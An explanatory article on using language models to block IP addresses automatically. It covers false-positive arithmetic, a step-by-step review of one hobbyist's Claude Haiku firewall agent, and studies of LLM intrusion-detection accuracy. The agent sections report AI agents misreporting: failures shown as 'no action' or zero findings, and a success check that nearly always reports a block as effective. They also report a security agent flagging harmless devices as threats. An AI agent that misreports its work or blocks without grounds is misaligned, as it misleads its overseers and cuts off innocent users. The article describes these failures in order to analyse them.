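# Automated IP Blocking by Language Models: Wrongful Blocks, Missed Attacks and Safeguards

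## What automated IP blocking is and how its errors are counted

An IP address is a number that identifies the sender or receiver of an internet connection. In automated IP blocking, software judges that an address is part of an attack and refuses all traffic to or from it without waiting for a person to agree. Security teams have long done this with simple counters and shared lists, but some newer systems use a large language model (LLM), a program that reads and produces text, to make the judgement. Both kinds of system can block people who did nothing wrong and let attackers through, and their errors are counted the same way. Much of the best evidence on these errors comes from systems without a language model.

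### Addresses, rules and blocklists

A firewall is a program or device that compares each packet of data with an ordered list of rules and then passes the packet or drops it. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) reduces the logic of most rules to five fields: source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol. A port is a number that picks out one service on a machine, such as 443 for encrypted web pages or 22 for remote logins. On a Linux machine one line is enough to shut out an address:

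`iptables -A INPUT -s 203.0.113.45 -j DROP`

The line adds a rule to the list for incoming packets. The rule discards any packet from 203.0.113.45 without a reply. Because it specifies no port, it stops web visits and email as well as password guessing. A block is a rule like this one, which stops all traffic from or to an address or a range of addresses. Writing 203.0.113.0/24 instead of the single address would extend the block to 256 addresses. The rule matches only the address, which may be used by one person or several thousand.

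A blocklist is a file of such addresses that a firewall checks connections against. Companies and volunteers publish them. Palo Alto Networks' *Bringing Precision AI to the network layer to block attacker internet infrastructure* reports that a new malicious host takes an average of 20 days to reach a customer's firewall through a conventional blocklist feed. The company sells a replacement for those feeds, so the figure deserves some caution.

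Other tools build their own list from what happens on the machine. Fail2ban, a common program on Linux servers, reads log files and counts failures such as wrong passwords. Its Debian manual page defines three settings: the number of failures that trigger a ban, the period in which they must occur, and the length of the ban. By default, five failures within ten minutes ban an address for ten minutes. This rule wrongly bans an employee who mistypes a password five times within ten minutes, and it misses an attacker who makes four guesses every ten minutes from each of a thousand addresses.

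Larger organisations automate blocking on the same principle. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the security team of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Since 2020, the team has run a "black hole router" that blocks addresses tied to certain alerts in real time, without involving a human or a language model.

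### Three jobs for a language model

Fail2ban counts. A language model reads, and developers have put it to work at different points between the traffic and the firewall.

A language model can judge the raw traffic or logs itself. A record of a network connection is mostly numbers (duration, bytes sent, ports), so developers first turn it into text for the model to classify. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) rates such detectors as competitive with older machine-learning classifiers on standard benchmarks, but reports that their probabilities are often poorly calibrated and that confident errors are common. If a model is well calibrated, its verdicts at 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. Blocking only above a confidence threshold, such as 95%, is the obvious safeguard, but it guarantees no particular error rate when the probabilities are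 uncalibrated.

A language model can also weigh what other detectors have found. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) includes a prompt for this (a SOC is a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network). The prompt gives the model the description of the detection rule that fired, the machine concerned, the time, and the source and destination addresses if the alert includes them. The model must name an action, such as `block_ip`, and its target in a fixed format that a program can parse. A model used this way can dismiss false alarms, but it cannot catch an attack that raised no alert. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could match against network alerts from 2018 to 2022, four were undetectable from those alerts.

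Finally, the model can write the rule. In *PACE*, Samdaliri and Yao (2025) had ChatGPT-5 produce firewall rules as structured text with an action, an address, a port, a protocol and a written justification. This step can introduce another kind of error, because the model may reach the right verdict but write a rule that names the wrong address or covers far too much. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* warns against letting a general model produce device commands directly, and PACE puts a verifier between the model and the firewall for the same reason.

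Real designs combine these jobs. In *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026), a sensor raises a trigger, and a model then queries the logs itself and requests a network block. The team ran the system 18 times against a simulated ransomware attack. It blocked and contained the attack in 13 trials, produced a malformed report in four, and decided to take no action in one. Every trial contained an attack, so the results are evidence of how often the system catches attackers. The experiment did not cover the operational false positive rate.

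### The argument from time

The case for taking people out of the decision rests on speed. Samdaliri and Yao express the delay before a defence takes hold, the time to mitigation, as a sum:

TTM = T(detect) + T(analyse) + T(deploy)

Detection ends when something flags the activity. Analysis means working out what the activity is and how to respond, and deployment means writing the rule and installing it on the firewall. Automated detectors shorten detection and part of analysis, but deployment time still depends mostly on people. Samdaliri and Yao put manual deployment at up to "tens of minutes", a figure they take from a 2007 paper on firewalls, so it may be too low or too high for a modern team.

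Attackers often need less time. CrowdStrike (2026), a company that sells defences, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first access to a second system, an interval it calls "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds. In November 2021 an attacker found an exposed database port at the Illinois centre at 03:42 and by 03:44 had downloaded three files to the server, at least one of them malicious. Human analysts can't reliably respond within two minutes in the middle of the night, but a language model might. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured between 0.9 and 6 seconds per alert for the model's part of the work.

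In the same case, a block could have done the most good the day before, when the attacker made several failed connection attempts on other servers. If those came from the same address, an automatic block on the first evening would have forced the attacker at least to change address. Speed hardly mattered at that point, though it matters a great deal against a 27-second breakout. In both situations, automatic blocking leaves less time for somebody to notice that the address belongs to a customer. How much harm that does depends on how often the software is wrong.

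### Two errors and the rates built on them

A false positive is harmless traffic, or a harmless address, that the system classifies as malicious. A false negative is malicious traffic, or a malicious address, that the system classifies as harmless or never classifies at all. The four attacks in Illinois that left no usable alert were false negatives.

Four rates describe how often this happens, and each is a share of something different:

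- The base rate, *b*, is the share of all judged cases that are malicious.
- Recall, *r*, is the share of malicious cases that the system judges malicious. One minus recall is the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless cases that the system judges malicious. *HIDBench* (2026), a test of language models on the logs of individual computers, uses this same definition.
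- Precision is the share of cases judged malicious that really are malicious.

Recall and the false positive rate describe the detector. Precision describes the blocks that come out, and it depends on the base rate too. Suppose a system judges *N* addresses. Of these, *bN* are malicious, and it blocks *brN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and it blocks (1 − *b*)*fN* of those. Dividing the correct blocks by all blocks makes *N* cancel:

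precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If a system judges 1,000,000 addresses a day and 0.1% of them are malicious, a recall of 95% means it blocks 950 of the 1,000 malicious addresses and misses 50. A false positive rate of 1% means it also wrongly blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Not blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
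| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,940 blocked addresses, 950 are malicious, so precision is 8.7%. More than nine in ten blocks are wrongful, and 50 attackers still get through. Harmless addresses outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so blocking just 1% of them produces far more wrongful blocks than correct ones.

Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would lift it to 49%. To reach 90% precision, the system could make only about 106 wrongful blocks a day. That is a false positive rate of about 0.011%, or roughly one harmless address in 9,500.

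Other summary figures hide this. The system in the table is right about 98.996% of addresses, but a system that never blocked anything would be right about 99.9%. Of the addresses that the table's system leaves unblocked, 99.995% are harmless, even though it misses 5% of the attackers. None of these rates counts innocent people who share a correctly blocked address.

The 0.1% in the example is an assumption, and real base rates vary widely depending on what counts as malicious. Yang and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts over four years, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. Only 0.01% belonged to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were "benign triggers", where a detection rule matched the activity it was written to detect but the activity had a legitimate business reason. On those alerts, a model with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision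 of about 0.9% if only successful attacks count as malicious, and about 97% if failed attempts count too, as they reasonably would for a blocker.

The second figure is too optimistic because it applies a false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic to alerts. Harmless alerts have already looked suspicious to one detector, so a model will probably misjudge a larger share of them. The data also come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and they count alerts, whereas a blocker would count addresses. Still, the range from 0.9% to 97% shows how little can be learned about a detector's blocks from its own rates without the base rate.

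### Axelsson's argument

The formula is Bayes' theorem. In its classic application to intrusion detection, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Stefan Axelsson (1999) argued that, contrary to earlier belief, the false alarm rate is the factor that limits a detector's performance. The base-rate fallacy is the human habit of ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a positive test for it.

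The following year, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* worked the argument through for an imaginary site with a few dozen users. The site produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic recall of 70%, the share drops to 58%. Axelsson also considered a limit of 100 false alarms a day. At that limit, with at most two real alarms, precision is about 2%. He concluded that one should measure false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not against the number of possible false alarms. Several of the detectors he reviewed, none of them a language model, had false alarm rates ten to a thousand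 times too high.

He acknowledged that relying on his own estimates of the probabilities was a weakness, and he called for measurements to replace them. The Illinois figures are one such measurement. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) presents them alongside his result and describes the later research on alert overload as a response to that result.

Axelsson's argument changes somewhat when a machine acts on the alarms. He worried that a security officer would learn to ignore a system that was mostly wrong, and cited research on power stations and factories which suggested that operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. An automatic blocker keeps acting on its verdicts however many have been wrong, so low precision means that people cannot reach a website. This makes his requirement stricter in one respect, because a wrongful block cuts off somebody else's connection,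 while a false alarm on a screen takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. The requirement can also be looser when blocks are short, since one that expires after ten minutes may be tolerable at a precision that an analyst would find unworkable.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* later treated acting on every alarm as the costly mistake and proposed waiting-time policies instead. A system that sends a language model's verdicts straight to the firewall returns to acting on every alarm.

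Canale instead ranks detectors by the share of attacks they find before exceeding a fixed number of false positives a day, ten in most of his tests. In his simulated company network, modelled on Google's published infrastructure, a set of simple signature rules found 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. When limited to 100 false positives a day, the same rules found 1%. A language model that screened alerts removed 90% of the false positives it saw but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks.

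Rates from a simulator do not transfer to a real network, but they can illustrate the trade-off. If such a model screened the 10,940 blocks in the table above, wrongful blocks would fall from 9,990 to 999 and precision would rise to between 35% and 40%, but missed attackers would rise from 50 to roughly 345–470. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed attacker does compared with a wrongful block, which the formula does not measure.

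### A percentage of what?

The standard meaning of "false positive rate" is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, but people also use it for the share of flagged cases that are harmless. In the worked example, the first is 1% and the second is 91.3%.

It is easy to confuse the share of harmless traffic that triggers an alarm with the share of alarms that are false. Axelsson defines the false alarm rate in the standard way, as the first of these, but a page or so later writes of "a 50% false alarm rate of a total 100 alarms", which can only mean a share of the alarms. Samdaliri and Yao compare a machine-learning detector's false positive rate of 8.6% with rates of "50% - 90%" for traditional signature tools and conclude that detection has greatly improved, but they do not specify what either figure is a share of. A tool that flagged half of all harmless traffic would be unusable,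 so the higher range is very probably a share of alarms. If so, the two figures are not comparable.

Palo Alto Networks' *Introducing Advanced IP Defense* describes the service as a cloud database that labels public IP addresses based on their observed behaviour, their ownership and threat intelligence. Labels include "Malware C2" (a server that controls infected machines) and "Tor Exit Node", and firewalls block or allow addresses by label. The company's *Report Advanced IP Defense False Positives* states that the service "maintains a false positive rate of 1% or less for IP attribution". The company mentions no language model in the service, and the figure is not evidence of how often a language model would make such errors.

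If the 1% is a share of harmless addresses, a system with that rate would wrongly block 9,990 addresses a day in the worked example. If it is a share of blocked addresses, the number is about 10. Which is meant is unclear from the page with the claim, the introduction, the guide *Advanced IP Defense Best Practices* and the company's blog post on the product, which promises an "exceptionally high standard of precision" but gives no number. "Attribution" might also cover every label, including neutral ones such as the name of a cloud provider, and then the figure would be of little use for estimating wrongful blocks.

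The company claims to track over 8 million active threat hosts, and there are roughly 3.7 billion publicly routable IPv4 addresses. If the one per cent were a share of all those addresses, about 37 million would be wrongly labelled, several times more than all the threats on the list. The figure is therefore more likely a share of the labels, which would still allow some 80,000 wrong entries among 8 million. This is an inference, so a customer deciding whether to let the labels block traffic automatically should ask the vendor for the denominator.

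Even an error rate with a clear denominator can mislead if its unit is wrong. Axelsson raised this as the unit of analysis problem, the problem of deciding how much data makes up one case. Researchers often test models on single connections or log entries, but a block applies to an address, which may produce hundreds of connections a day. Suppose a model wrongly flags one harmless connection in a thousand, and one flag is enough for a block. An address with 100 harmless connections a day then has a 9.5% chance of being wrongly blocked that day, if the errors are independent. Errors are seldom independent, since a model that wrongly flags a nightly backup job once will tend to flag it every night. The wrongful blocks therefore fall on fewer addresses, whose users are blocked repeatedly.

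## How one blocking agent works, step by step

Byrn Baker (2026), in the blog series *Building Convergence*, describes an agent that uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, to block addresses on a home firewall running pfSense. The network is small; Baker lists two Cisco switches and two storage devices. The posts include the prompt, much of the source code and a list of bugs, so readers can follow a verdict from the evidence to the firewall rule and see where errors enter.

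Other services supply the evidence. The model weighs it and fills in a form, and ordinary code turns the form into a block.

### A score that precedes the model

Once an hour, a program that Baker built earlier in the series lists the 50 outside addresses whose packets the firewall blocked most often in the past hour, and the 20 outside addresses that the home's own devices contacted most. It looks up each address in four databases and keeps the results for 24 hours. AbuseIPDB collects complaints from its users and turns them into a confidence score from 0 to 100. Members of AlienVault's OTX share threat reports called "pulses", and the program counts those that mention the address. GreyNoise labels addresses that scan the internet, and IPInfo gives the address's owner and country.

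AbuseIPDB, OTX and GreyNoise feed a score from 0 to 100:

score = 0.5 × *A* + 1.5 × min(*P*, 20) + *G*

Here *A* is the AbuseIPDB score and *P* is the number of pulses. *G* is 20 if GreyNoise labels the address malicious, 5 if the label is "unknown" or "noise", and 0 otherwise. Suppose 203.0.113.45 has the maximum AbuseIPDB score of 100, appears in 12 pulses, and is labeled malicious by GreyNoise. Its combined score is 50 + 18 + 20 = 88. With 17 pulses, it would be 95.5.

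The agent blocks an address without human approval at a score of 95, which requires a "malicious" label, an AbuseIPDB score of at least 90 and at least 17 pulses. These demanding requirements lend some support to Baker's expectation that false positives at this level are rare. But the databases rate an address without showing who is using it today. Baker reasons that an address scoring 95 is almost certainly a scanner or a server that controls infected machines, not shared infrastructure, but the same address can be both malicious and shared.

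Missing data lowers the score. The code treats an absent GreyNoise label as "benign", which would lower the example's score from 88 to 68 and remove it from consideration. Without an answer from AbuseIPDB, no address can score above 50. Lookups failed in an early version of the agent, which sent GreyNoise about 70 requests in under a second and hit the service's limit after about ten addresses. Baker has since spaced the requests out, but the agent still misses attackers when either database is down.

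The choice of addresses also causes missed attacks. An outside address makes the list of 50 only if the firewall is already dropping some of its packets. An attacker who guesses passwords through a port the firewall leaves open, and tries no other ports, has no packets blocked and so never gets a score. An attacker who works slowly enough to stay out of the top 50 never gets a score either.

### What the model reads and what it can answer

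Every ten minutes the agent fetches the current scores. It passes an address to the model if the score is at least 80, a flag marks the address as a known bad actor, and no flag marks it as a likely false positive. The bad-actor flag adds little, because an address needs at least seven pulses to reach 80 and more than two are enough to set the flag. The false-positive flag matters more. The scoring program sets it when GreyNoise lists the address as part of a common harmless service, or when the address's owner is on a list of large technology companies.

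The agent polls the scores every ten minutes, but they change only once an hour, so most polls reread old ones. In Baker's tests, the firewall then took another two to four minutes to apply a new block. An attacker who first appears just after an hourly run can therefore have more than 70 minutes before being blocked. The average wait for the next run is half an hour, while CrowdStrike's average breakout time is 29 minutes. The agent's blocks will therefore often come too late to stop an intruder's first move, although they may still hinder one who comes back.

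The agent prompts the model for one safe, reversible action. The prompt contains the address, the direction of the traffic, the number of events in the past hour, the number of times the agent has blocked the address before, the database results, some traffic counts and an excerpt from a threat summary. It doesn't include the packets themselves. The same model, Claude Haiku, wrote the threat summary largely from the same database results, so the summary is not independent evidence.

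The prompt then sets out five "hard constraints":

- If the false-positive flag is set, the answer must be "no action".
- If the score is below 80, the answer must be "no action".
- The model must never block private addresses, the ones that home networks use internally.
- It must never block Cloudflare, Akamai, Fastly, Google, Apple or Microsoft unless the AbuseIPDB score is above 80.
- It may block a destination of outbound traffic only if the score is above 85 and the AbuseIPDB score is above 60.

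Baker worded these rules as absolute stops so that the model would not weigh them against other factors, but a prompt can't guarantee that. The same prompt forbids Markdown, and Claude Haiku occasionally adds it anyway, so the code has to strip it out. The rules on the false-positive flag and the minimum score are safer because code applies both before it calls the model. The other three depend on the model following the prompt, at least in the code Baker prints.

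The rules make little difference to automatic blocks. An address that scores 95 has an AbuseIPDB score of at least 90, so it falls under the exception for large companies and meets the threshold for outbound traffic. A private address is unlikely to have complaints in public databases. At this level the score in effect determines the outcome, and the model can only decline on its own judgement or choose how long the block should last.

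It returns JSON, a text format that programs can parse, with fields for the action, the address, a reason, a duration in hours, a confidence of high, medium or low, and notes. Under the thresholds that Baker describes, an automatic block depends on the score, not the confidence.

The prompt suggests blocking an address for 12 hours if its score is borderline, 24 hours if it has a high score and is a first sighting, 72 hours if it is a persistent bad actor, and a week if the agent has blocked it at least five times or it caused at least 50 events in the past hour. These categories overlap. A persistent bad actor is defined as an address with more than five pulses and an AbuseIPDB score above 70. Every address that scores 95 meets that definition, even if the agent has never seen it before, so the model chooses whether to block such a new address for 24 or 72 hours.

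If the model returns nothing, returns invalid JSON or cannot be reached, the code substitutes "no action". This is called failing open, because traffic passes when the system breaks. It is a sensible default for software that could otherwise cut off connections because of a network error. But the agent also sets a four-hour marker on each address it has handled, including those that ended in "no action", and skips the address until the marker expires. An attacker with a score of 99 can therefore stay unblocked for four more hours because one connection to Anthropic dropped.

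### Who decides

At a score of 95 or more, the agent carries out the model's proposal at once. From 80 to 94, it posts the proposal to Discord, a chat service, and waits. Baker can type `/pending` to list the open proposals, `/approve` or `/reject` with an identifier to decide one, and `/approve-all` or `/reject-all` to decide them all. An unanswered proposal lapses after four hours and the address stays unblocked, so an attacker who scores 94 at midnight may well remain unblocked all night.

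The agent may take five actions in any 60 minutes. Baker chose a moving window because a counter that reset on the hour would allow five blocks at 2:59 and five more at 3:00. The limit is meant to cap unattended blocks at 120 a day.

People are exempt from the cap. An early version did apply it to them, so `/approve-all` on a queue of 26 might approve four and skip 22. Baker dropped this, reasoning that a person who has reviewed each proposal has already exercised judgement. But `/approve-all` doesn't require a review, and `/pending` shows at most ten proposals, so with 26 waiting the command also approves the 16 that the list leaves out. Each proposal did arrive earlier as a separate message, so an attentive owner could have read them all, though that is a lot to expect with 26 waiting.

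The cap doesn't limit human approvals, but they still count toward it. If Baker approves 20 proposals together, the agent can't block anything by itself for the next hour, whatever the score.

### From the decision to the firewall

The agent starts in a dry run, recording the blocks it would make without making them, until the owner switches this mode off. It then tries up to three ways of adding a block to the firewall and stops at the first that works: pfSense's own programming interface, a remote call that runs PHP code on the firewall, and a command over SSH (an encrypted remote login). Baker expects most people to use the PHP call because it needs only the administrator's name and password. This gives the agent administrator access to the whole firewall, although its task is only to add an address to a list. Blocks made over SSH disappear when the firewall restarts.

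pfSense calls such a list an alias. A single block rule refers to the alias, so adding an address to it has the same effect as writing a new rule for that address.

If the firewall accepts the change, the agent waits five minutes and compares the new traffic counts with the earlier ones. It then raises its count of blocks for that address and posts the outcome and the new total to Discord. The block count expires only after a year without a new block.

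Each step goes into an audit trail in Git, the system that programmers use to track versions of files. An automatic decision has its own branch with eight numbered files:

1. the threat data and settings
2. the traffic counts before the block
3. the exact prompt
4. the model's answer
5. the decision and the reason for it
6. the firewall's response
7. the comparison of traffic counts
8. the outcome

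Someone who has to explain a block six months later can read the exact input the model received, which an ordinary log doesn't include. This matters because the databases' ratings of the address will have changed by then.

Baker calls the audit trail legally defensible because no one rewrites the branches and any alteration would change Git's checksums. But only someone who has kept an earlier copy or its checksum can detect an alteration, and the trail is kept in the system's own storage. If the audit trail fails, the agent still makes the block. Baker chose this deliberately and regards the record as secondary to the security action.

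### The faults that Baker found

The worst fault concerned `/approve-all`. Baker approved about 20 proposals together, and every call to the firewall reported success, but only one address appeared in the alias. The owner therefore had every reason to believe that the firewall was blocking 19 attackers that it was letting through. To add an address, the code on the firewall reads the whole list, appends the address and writes the list back. With 20 tasks running at once, each read the same empty list, added its own address and overwrote the others' work, so only the last address written remained. Small queues in testing had never triggered the problem. Baker fixed it with a lock that makes each task finish before the next begins, after which all 20 addresses went in.

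Baker also found a fault in the audit trail, which was supposed to cover every block but contained nothing about what happened after a person approved a proposal on Discord. The Discord commands passed the execution code an empty value instead of the audit session. According to a comment in the code, the session would reopen later, but it never did. After the fix, the trail records who approved the block, when, and whether they approved it singly or in bulk.

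A change of model then stopped the agent from blocking at all. Baker had added support for Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own hardware, and tried a model from the Qwen family that reasons at length before it answers. The model used its entire allowance of about 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) on reasoning and returned an empty answer. The code turned each empty answer into "no action", as designed, so from the outside the failure looked the same as finding nothing worth blocking. Baker traced the cause to a setting that should have switched the reasoning off. It had no effect through Ollama's OpenAI-compatible interface but worked through Ollama's native interface.

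Something similar happened later to a larger group of agents on the same network. When Baker's Anthropic account ran out of credit on a Friday evening, every agent reported zero findings.

These faults let attackers through or left gaps in the record. Baker reports no fault that blocked an innocent outside address, but one would be much harder to notice, because the owner can see that an address is missing from the alias, while a stranger who can't reach a home network has no obvious way to complain.

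### Further weaknesses in the printed code

Baker doesn't discuss the following weaknesses, which are inferences from the code in the posts. The posts contain only excerpts, so the full program may deal with some of these weaknesses.

**Missing data removes the main protection for large shared services.** The agent takes scores from a short list and the false-positive flag from a longer, slower report. If the report times out or has no entry for the address, the code sets "likely false positive" to false, and the prompt presents that default to the model as a fact. An address in Google's or Microsoft's cloud that scores 95 would then be described to the model as an ordinary threat, and the rule about large companies wouldn't protect it, because its AbuseIPDB score is above 80. Skipping the address until the next poll would delay the decision by ten minutes.

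The code takes the value to block from the model's JSON without comparing it with the address under review. If the model wrote 203.0.113.0/24 instead of 203.0.113.45/32, the agent would ask the firewall to block 256 addresses, and if the model miscopied a digit, the firewall would block an unrelated address. One line of code could catch both errors. The printed filter also omits the stated minimum of 85 for outbound destinations. It applies 80 in both directions, and the stricter limit appears only in the prompt. Baker wanted the higher minimum because a wrongful block on a destination affects everyone in the house who tries to reach it.

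**The limiter can undercount.** It stores each action under the time in whole seconds, so two actions recorded in the same second count as one. This is probably rare on the PHP route, where the lock makes tasks queue and each call takes between two and ten seconds. The five-minute wait may be a bigger problem, because the agent counts an action only after it ends. If the agent starts several blocks without waiting for each to finish, they can all pass the limit check before the first is counted. The printed code doesn't show whether the agent starts blocks this way.

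**The final check can hardly fail.** The agent judges a block effective if the firewall dropped no more packets from the address afterwards than before. But by default it counts packets dropped over the 60 minutes before the block and only the five minutes after. If an address sends one packet a minute that the firewall drops, and the new block has no effect, the counts are 60 and 5, and the agent reports success. The rate of dropped packets would have to rise more than twelvefold for the check to fail. The 19 addresses lost in the simultaneous writes would very probably have passed it.

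The search pattern also matches longer addresses that start with the same characters, so the count for 203.0.113.4 can include packets from 203.0.113.45. For outbound destinations, the check wrongly counts inbound packets, and there may be none before or after the block.

Even with better counting, this check could not show whether the verdict was right, because a block stops traffic from a wrongly blocked customer just as it stops traffic from an attacker. The agent also leaves the block in place when the check fails, since it removes an address only if the attempt to add it reported an error.

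**Nothing in the printed code removes an expired block.** Baker writes that blocks expire automatically, but the code that adds an address to the alias stores no end date. The duration the model chooses only sets how long the agent will ignore the address before judging it again. The listed parts of the program include no task for removing old entries, and neither the metrics nor the audit files mention removals. Unless the full program contains such a task, a block that the model set for 24 hours lasts until somebody deletes it by hand.

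**Past blocks count as evidence.** After five blocks, the prompt describes an address as a repeat offender and suggests a week's block and a permanent entry. Baker argues that five separate blocks demonstrate persistent malicious behaviour, but they show only that the agent has reached the same verdict five times. If the databases are wrong about an address, each mistaken block strengthens the case for a longer one. This would be worse if blocks did not expire, because the firewall could go on dropping packets from an address still in the alias, and the agent could go on counting new "offences".

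### A more autonomous successor

Baker later gave language models a larger role. A team of agents watched the network, each polling every five minutes, and at first they made no changes that could cause an outage. A security agent posted recommendations to Discord instead. Baker then gave it a tool for submitting addresses to the blocking agent and told it to act on threats, making recommendations only when no tool could do the job. Its submissions went through the same thresholds, cap and approval queue as before.

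The choice of model affected what the team noticed. In one polling cycle, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters produced seven findings and escalated none, while one with 480 billion produced twelve and escalated eight. The smaller model requested threat data from a web address that didn't exist, received an error and continued without the data. The larger one reported the error as a critical failure. This is a single comparison by the system's own builder, but it shows one way a model can miss an attack without judging it harmless.

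The team was also noisy. Baker reports that it produced 158 findings and 33 block submissions in six hours. The security agent flagged a storage device as a threat because it communicated with several parts of the network, as storage devices do. It also treated another agent's descriptions of network ports as suspicious. Baker also complains that the security agent blocked five addresses from the same range of 256 one at a time. This was the less harmful mistake for anyone else in that range, because a block on the whole range would have covered 251 more addresses.

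Baker doesn't say how many of the 33 submissions became blocks, or how many of those blocks were right. Baker eventually replaced the team, archived the original project and moved the blocking agent into another project, NetClaw, with its audit trail intact.

None of the posts gives a false positive rate, recall or precision for the blocking agent. The audit trail contains much of the data needed to estimate them, but when a person rejects a proposal, the agent removes it from the queue and adds nothing to the trail. Those rejections would have been the most direct evidence of how often the model proposes a block that its owner considers wrong.

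Even good figures from this network would be of little use in predicting results on other networks. Baker writes that wrongly blocking an inbound scanner "hurts nothing", which is nearly true for a home that offers no service to the public. But a shop, hospital or government office also receives inbound connections from the people it serves, and a wrongful block could shut them out.

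## How accurately language models judge traffic, logs and alerts

Baker published no error rates, but researchers have measured how well language models do parts of the same job, such as judging packets and connections, log lines, or alerts that another detector raised. The error rates in these studies apply to verdicts on single packets, log events or alerts, not to blocks.

### Packets and connections

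*A Systematic Comparison of Large Language Models Performance for Intrusion Detection* (Bui, Boffa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could act as an "AI firewall" that reads packet contents and rates the danger. The data are unusually realistic because they come from firewalls at Huawei and its customers, which recorded 2.06 million events with packets attached between May and October 2023. Each event triggered a firewall rule and has one of five labels: successful attack, malware (a virus, trojan or worm), failed attack, false alarm, or other.

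The first test used models with no extra training on this data. Sending customers' traffic to OpenAI was a privacy risk, so the team cleared a sample of only 100 events, 20 for each label. GPT-4 did best, labeling 45 events correctly, and GPT-3.5 did worst, with 27. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security*, a later review by Somani and Cherukuri (2025), gives the accuracy as 28% to 46%, but those figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

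For automatic blocking, a wrong label matters only if it changes whether a block follows. GPT-4 called 30 of the 40 malware and failed-attack events successful attacks, which is wrong but would lead to the same block. The paper counts every combination of true and predicted label, and from those counts one can work out the errors that matter more:

| Model | Right label (of 100) | Attacks not judged malicious (of 60) | False alarms judged malicious (of 20) | "Other" events judged malicious (of 20) |
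|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 19 | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 27 | 6 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 8 | 12 | 2 |

Both Llama 2 models judged all 100 events malicious, so they did no better than a program that blocks everything. GPT-4 missed 8 of the 60 attacks, a false negative rate of 13%, and judged 12 of the 20 false alarms (60%) malicious. If the "other" events also count as harmless, its false positive rate was 35%. All five models are now outdated, and the sample is so small that GPT-4's true error rate on false alarms could easily be 40% or 80%.

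The team then fine-tuned smaller models, training them further on labelled events. The main one was BERT, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters. It processes text but doesn't generate it, so it is not a large language model in the usual sense. The team trained it on about 17,000 events and tested it on about 412,000 others. Its recall averaged 88% across the five labels, almost the same as the best conventional machine-learning classifier's. A fine-tuned Mistral model with seven billion parameters did no better than BERT. It also lost its ability to generate text, so it could not explain its verdicts. *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models* (2024) criticises earlier studies for the same loss.

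BERT, trained on events up to 21 August and tested on later ones, had an average recall of 92% across five labels. The false positive rate cannot be calculated from this average. BERT could have misclassified as many as 41% of the false alarms and still averaged 92% if it made no errors on the other four labels.

Average recall fell to 73% when the training data ended six days earlier, on 15 August. Bui and colleagues attribute the fall to new kinds of attack. But their timeline shows that most events labelled "false alarm" arrived between 15 and 19 August, so new kinds of harmless traffic may explain part of it. If so, a blocker could make a burst of wrongful blocks whenever an organisation installs new software that produces unfamiliar but harmless traffic.

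In the full design, the small model rates every event and a language model explains the few that need a person's attention. *Language Models and Cybersecurity* (Boffa, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, describes the same hybrid system and experiment, so the two works count as one piece of evidence. The accuracy figures for the trained system cover only the small model, because the team did not measure the quality of the explanations. Speed is one reason for dividing the work. BERT took about 40 milliseconds per event, while the untuned language models took about ten seconds. At ten seconds each, a model that handles one event at a time gets through 8,640 a day, but the Illinois research centre received at least 24,000 alerts a day.

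Cui, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *TrafficLLM*, trained a language model on network traffic. Ordinary language models split their input into tokens, fragments that suit words but not network data. Even after training, Llama 2 with its standard tokens reached only 79.5% accuracy on a dataset of malware and ordinary applications. When it was trained on three traffic tasks at once, its average accuracy was 10.2%. TrafficLLM adds tokens made for network data and is trained in two stages, first to understand an analyst's instructions and then to recognise the traffic patterns for each task.

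On the same malware data, its F1 score was 0.995. Its scores on ten public datasets range from 0.932 to 0.996, but only five concern attacks. The other five test whether the model can identify the application, website or activity that produced the traffic. The paper reports an average of 0.9875, but the ten scores in its tables average 0.971. On 61,000 web requests from a 2010 dataset, precision was 98.7% and recall was 98.2%.

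Cui and colleagues also tested the model on attacks that were not in its training data. They trained it on harmless traffic and the first stage of an intrusion, in which the attacker looks for weaknesses, then tested it on the three later stages. F1 averaged 0.893, compared with 0.981 in the ordinary test on the same dataset. They also tested the model on enterprise traffic, where the abstract describes detection as accurate but gives no error rate.

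A newer comparison, *Evaluating large language models effectiveness for flow-based intrusion detection*, tests GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and Llama 3.2 1B against conventional classifiers. These three models are very small by current standards, so their results, like the results above, don't show how a current general-purpose model would judge connections.

### Log lines

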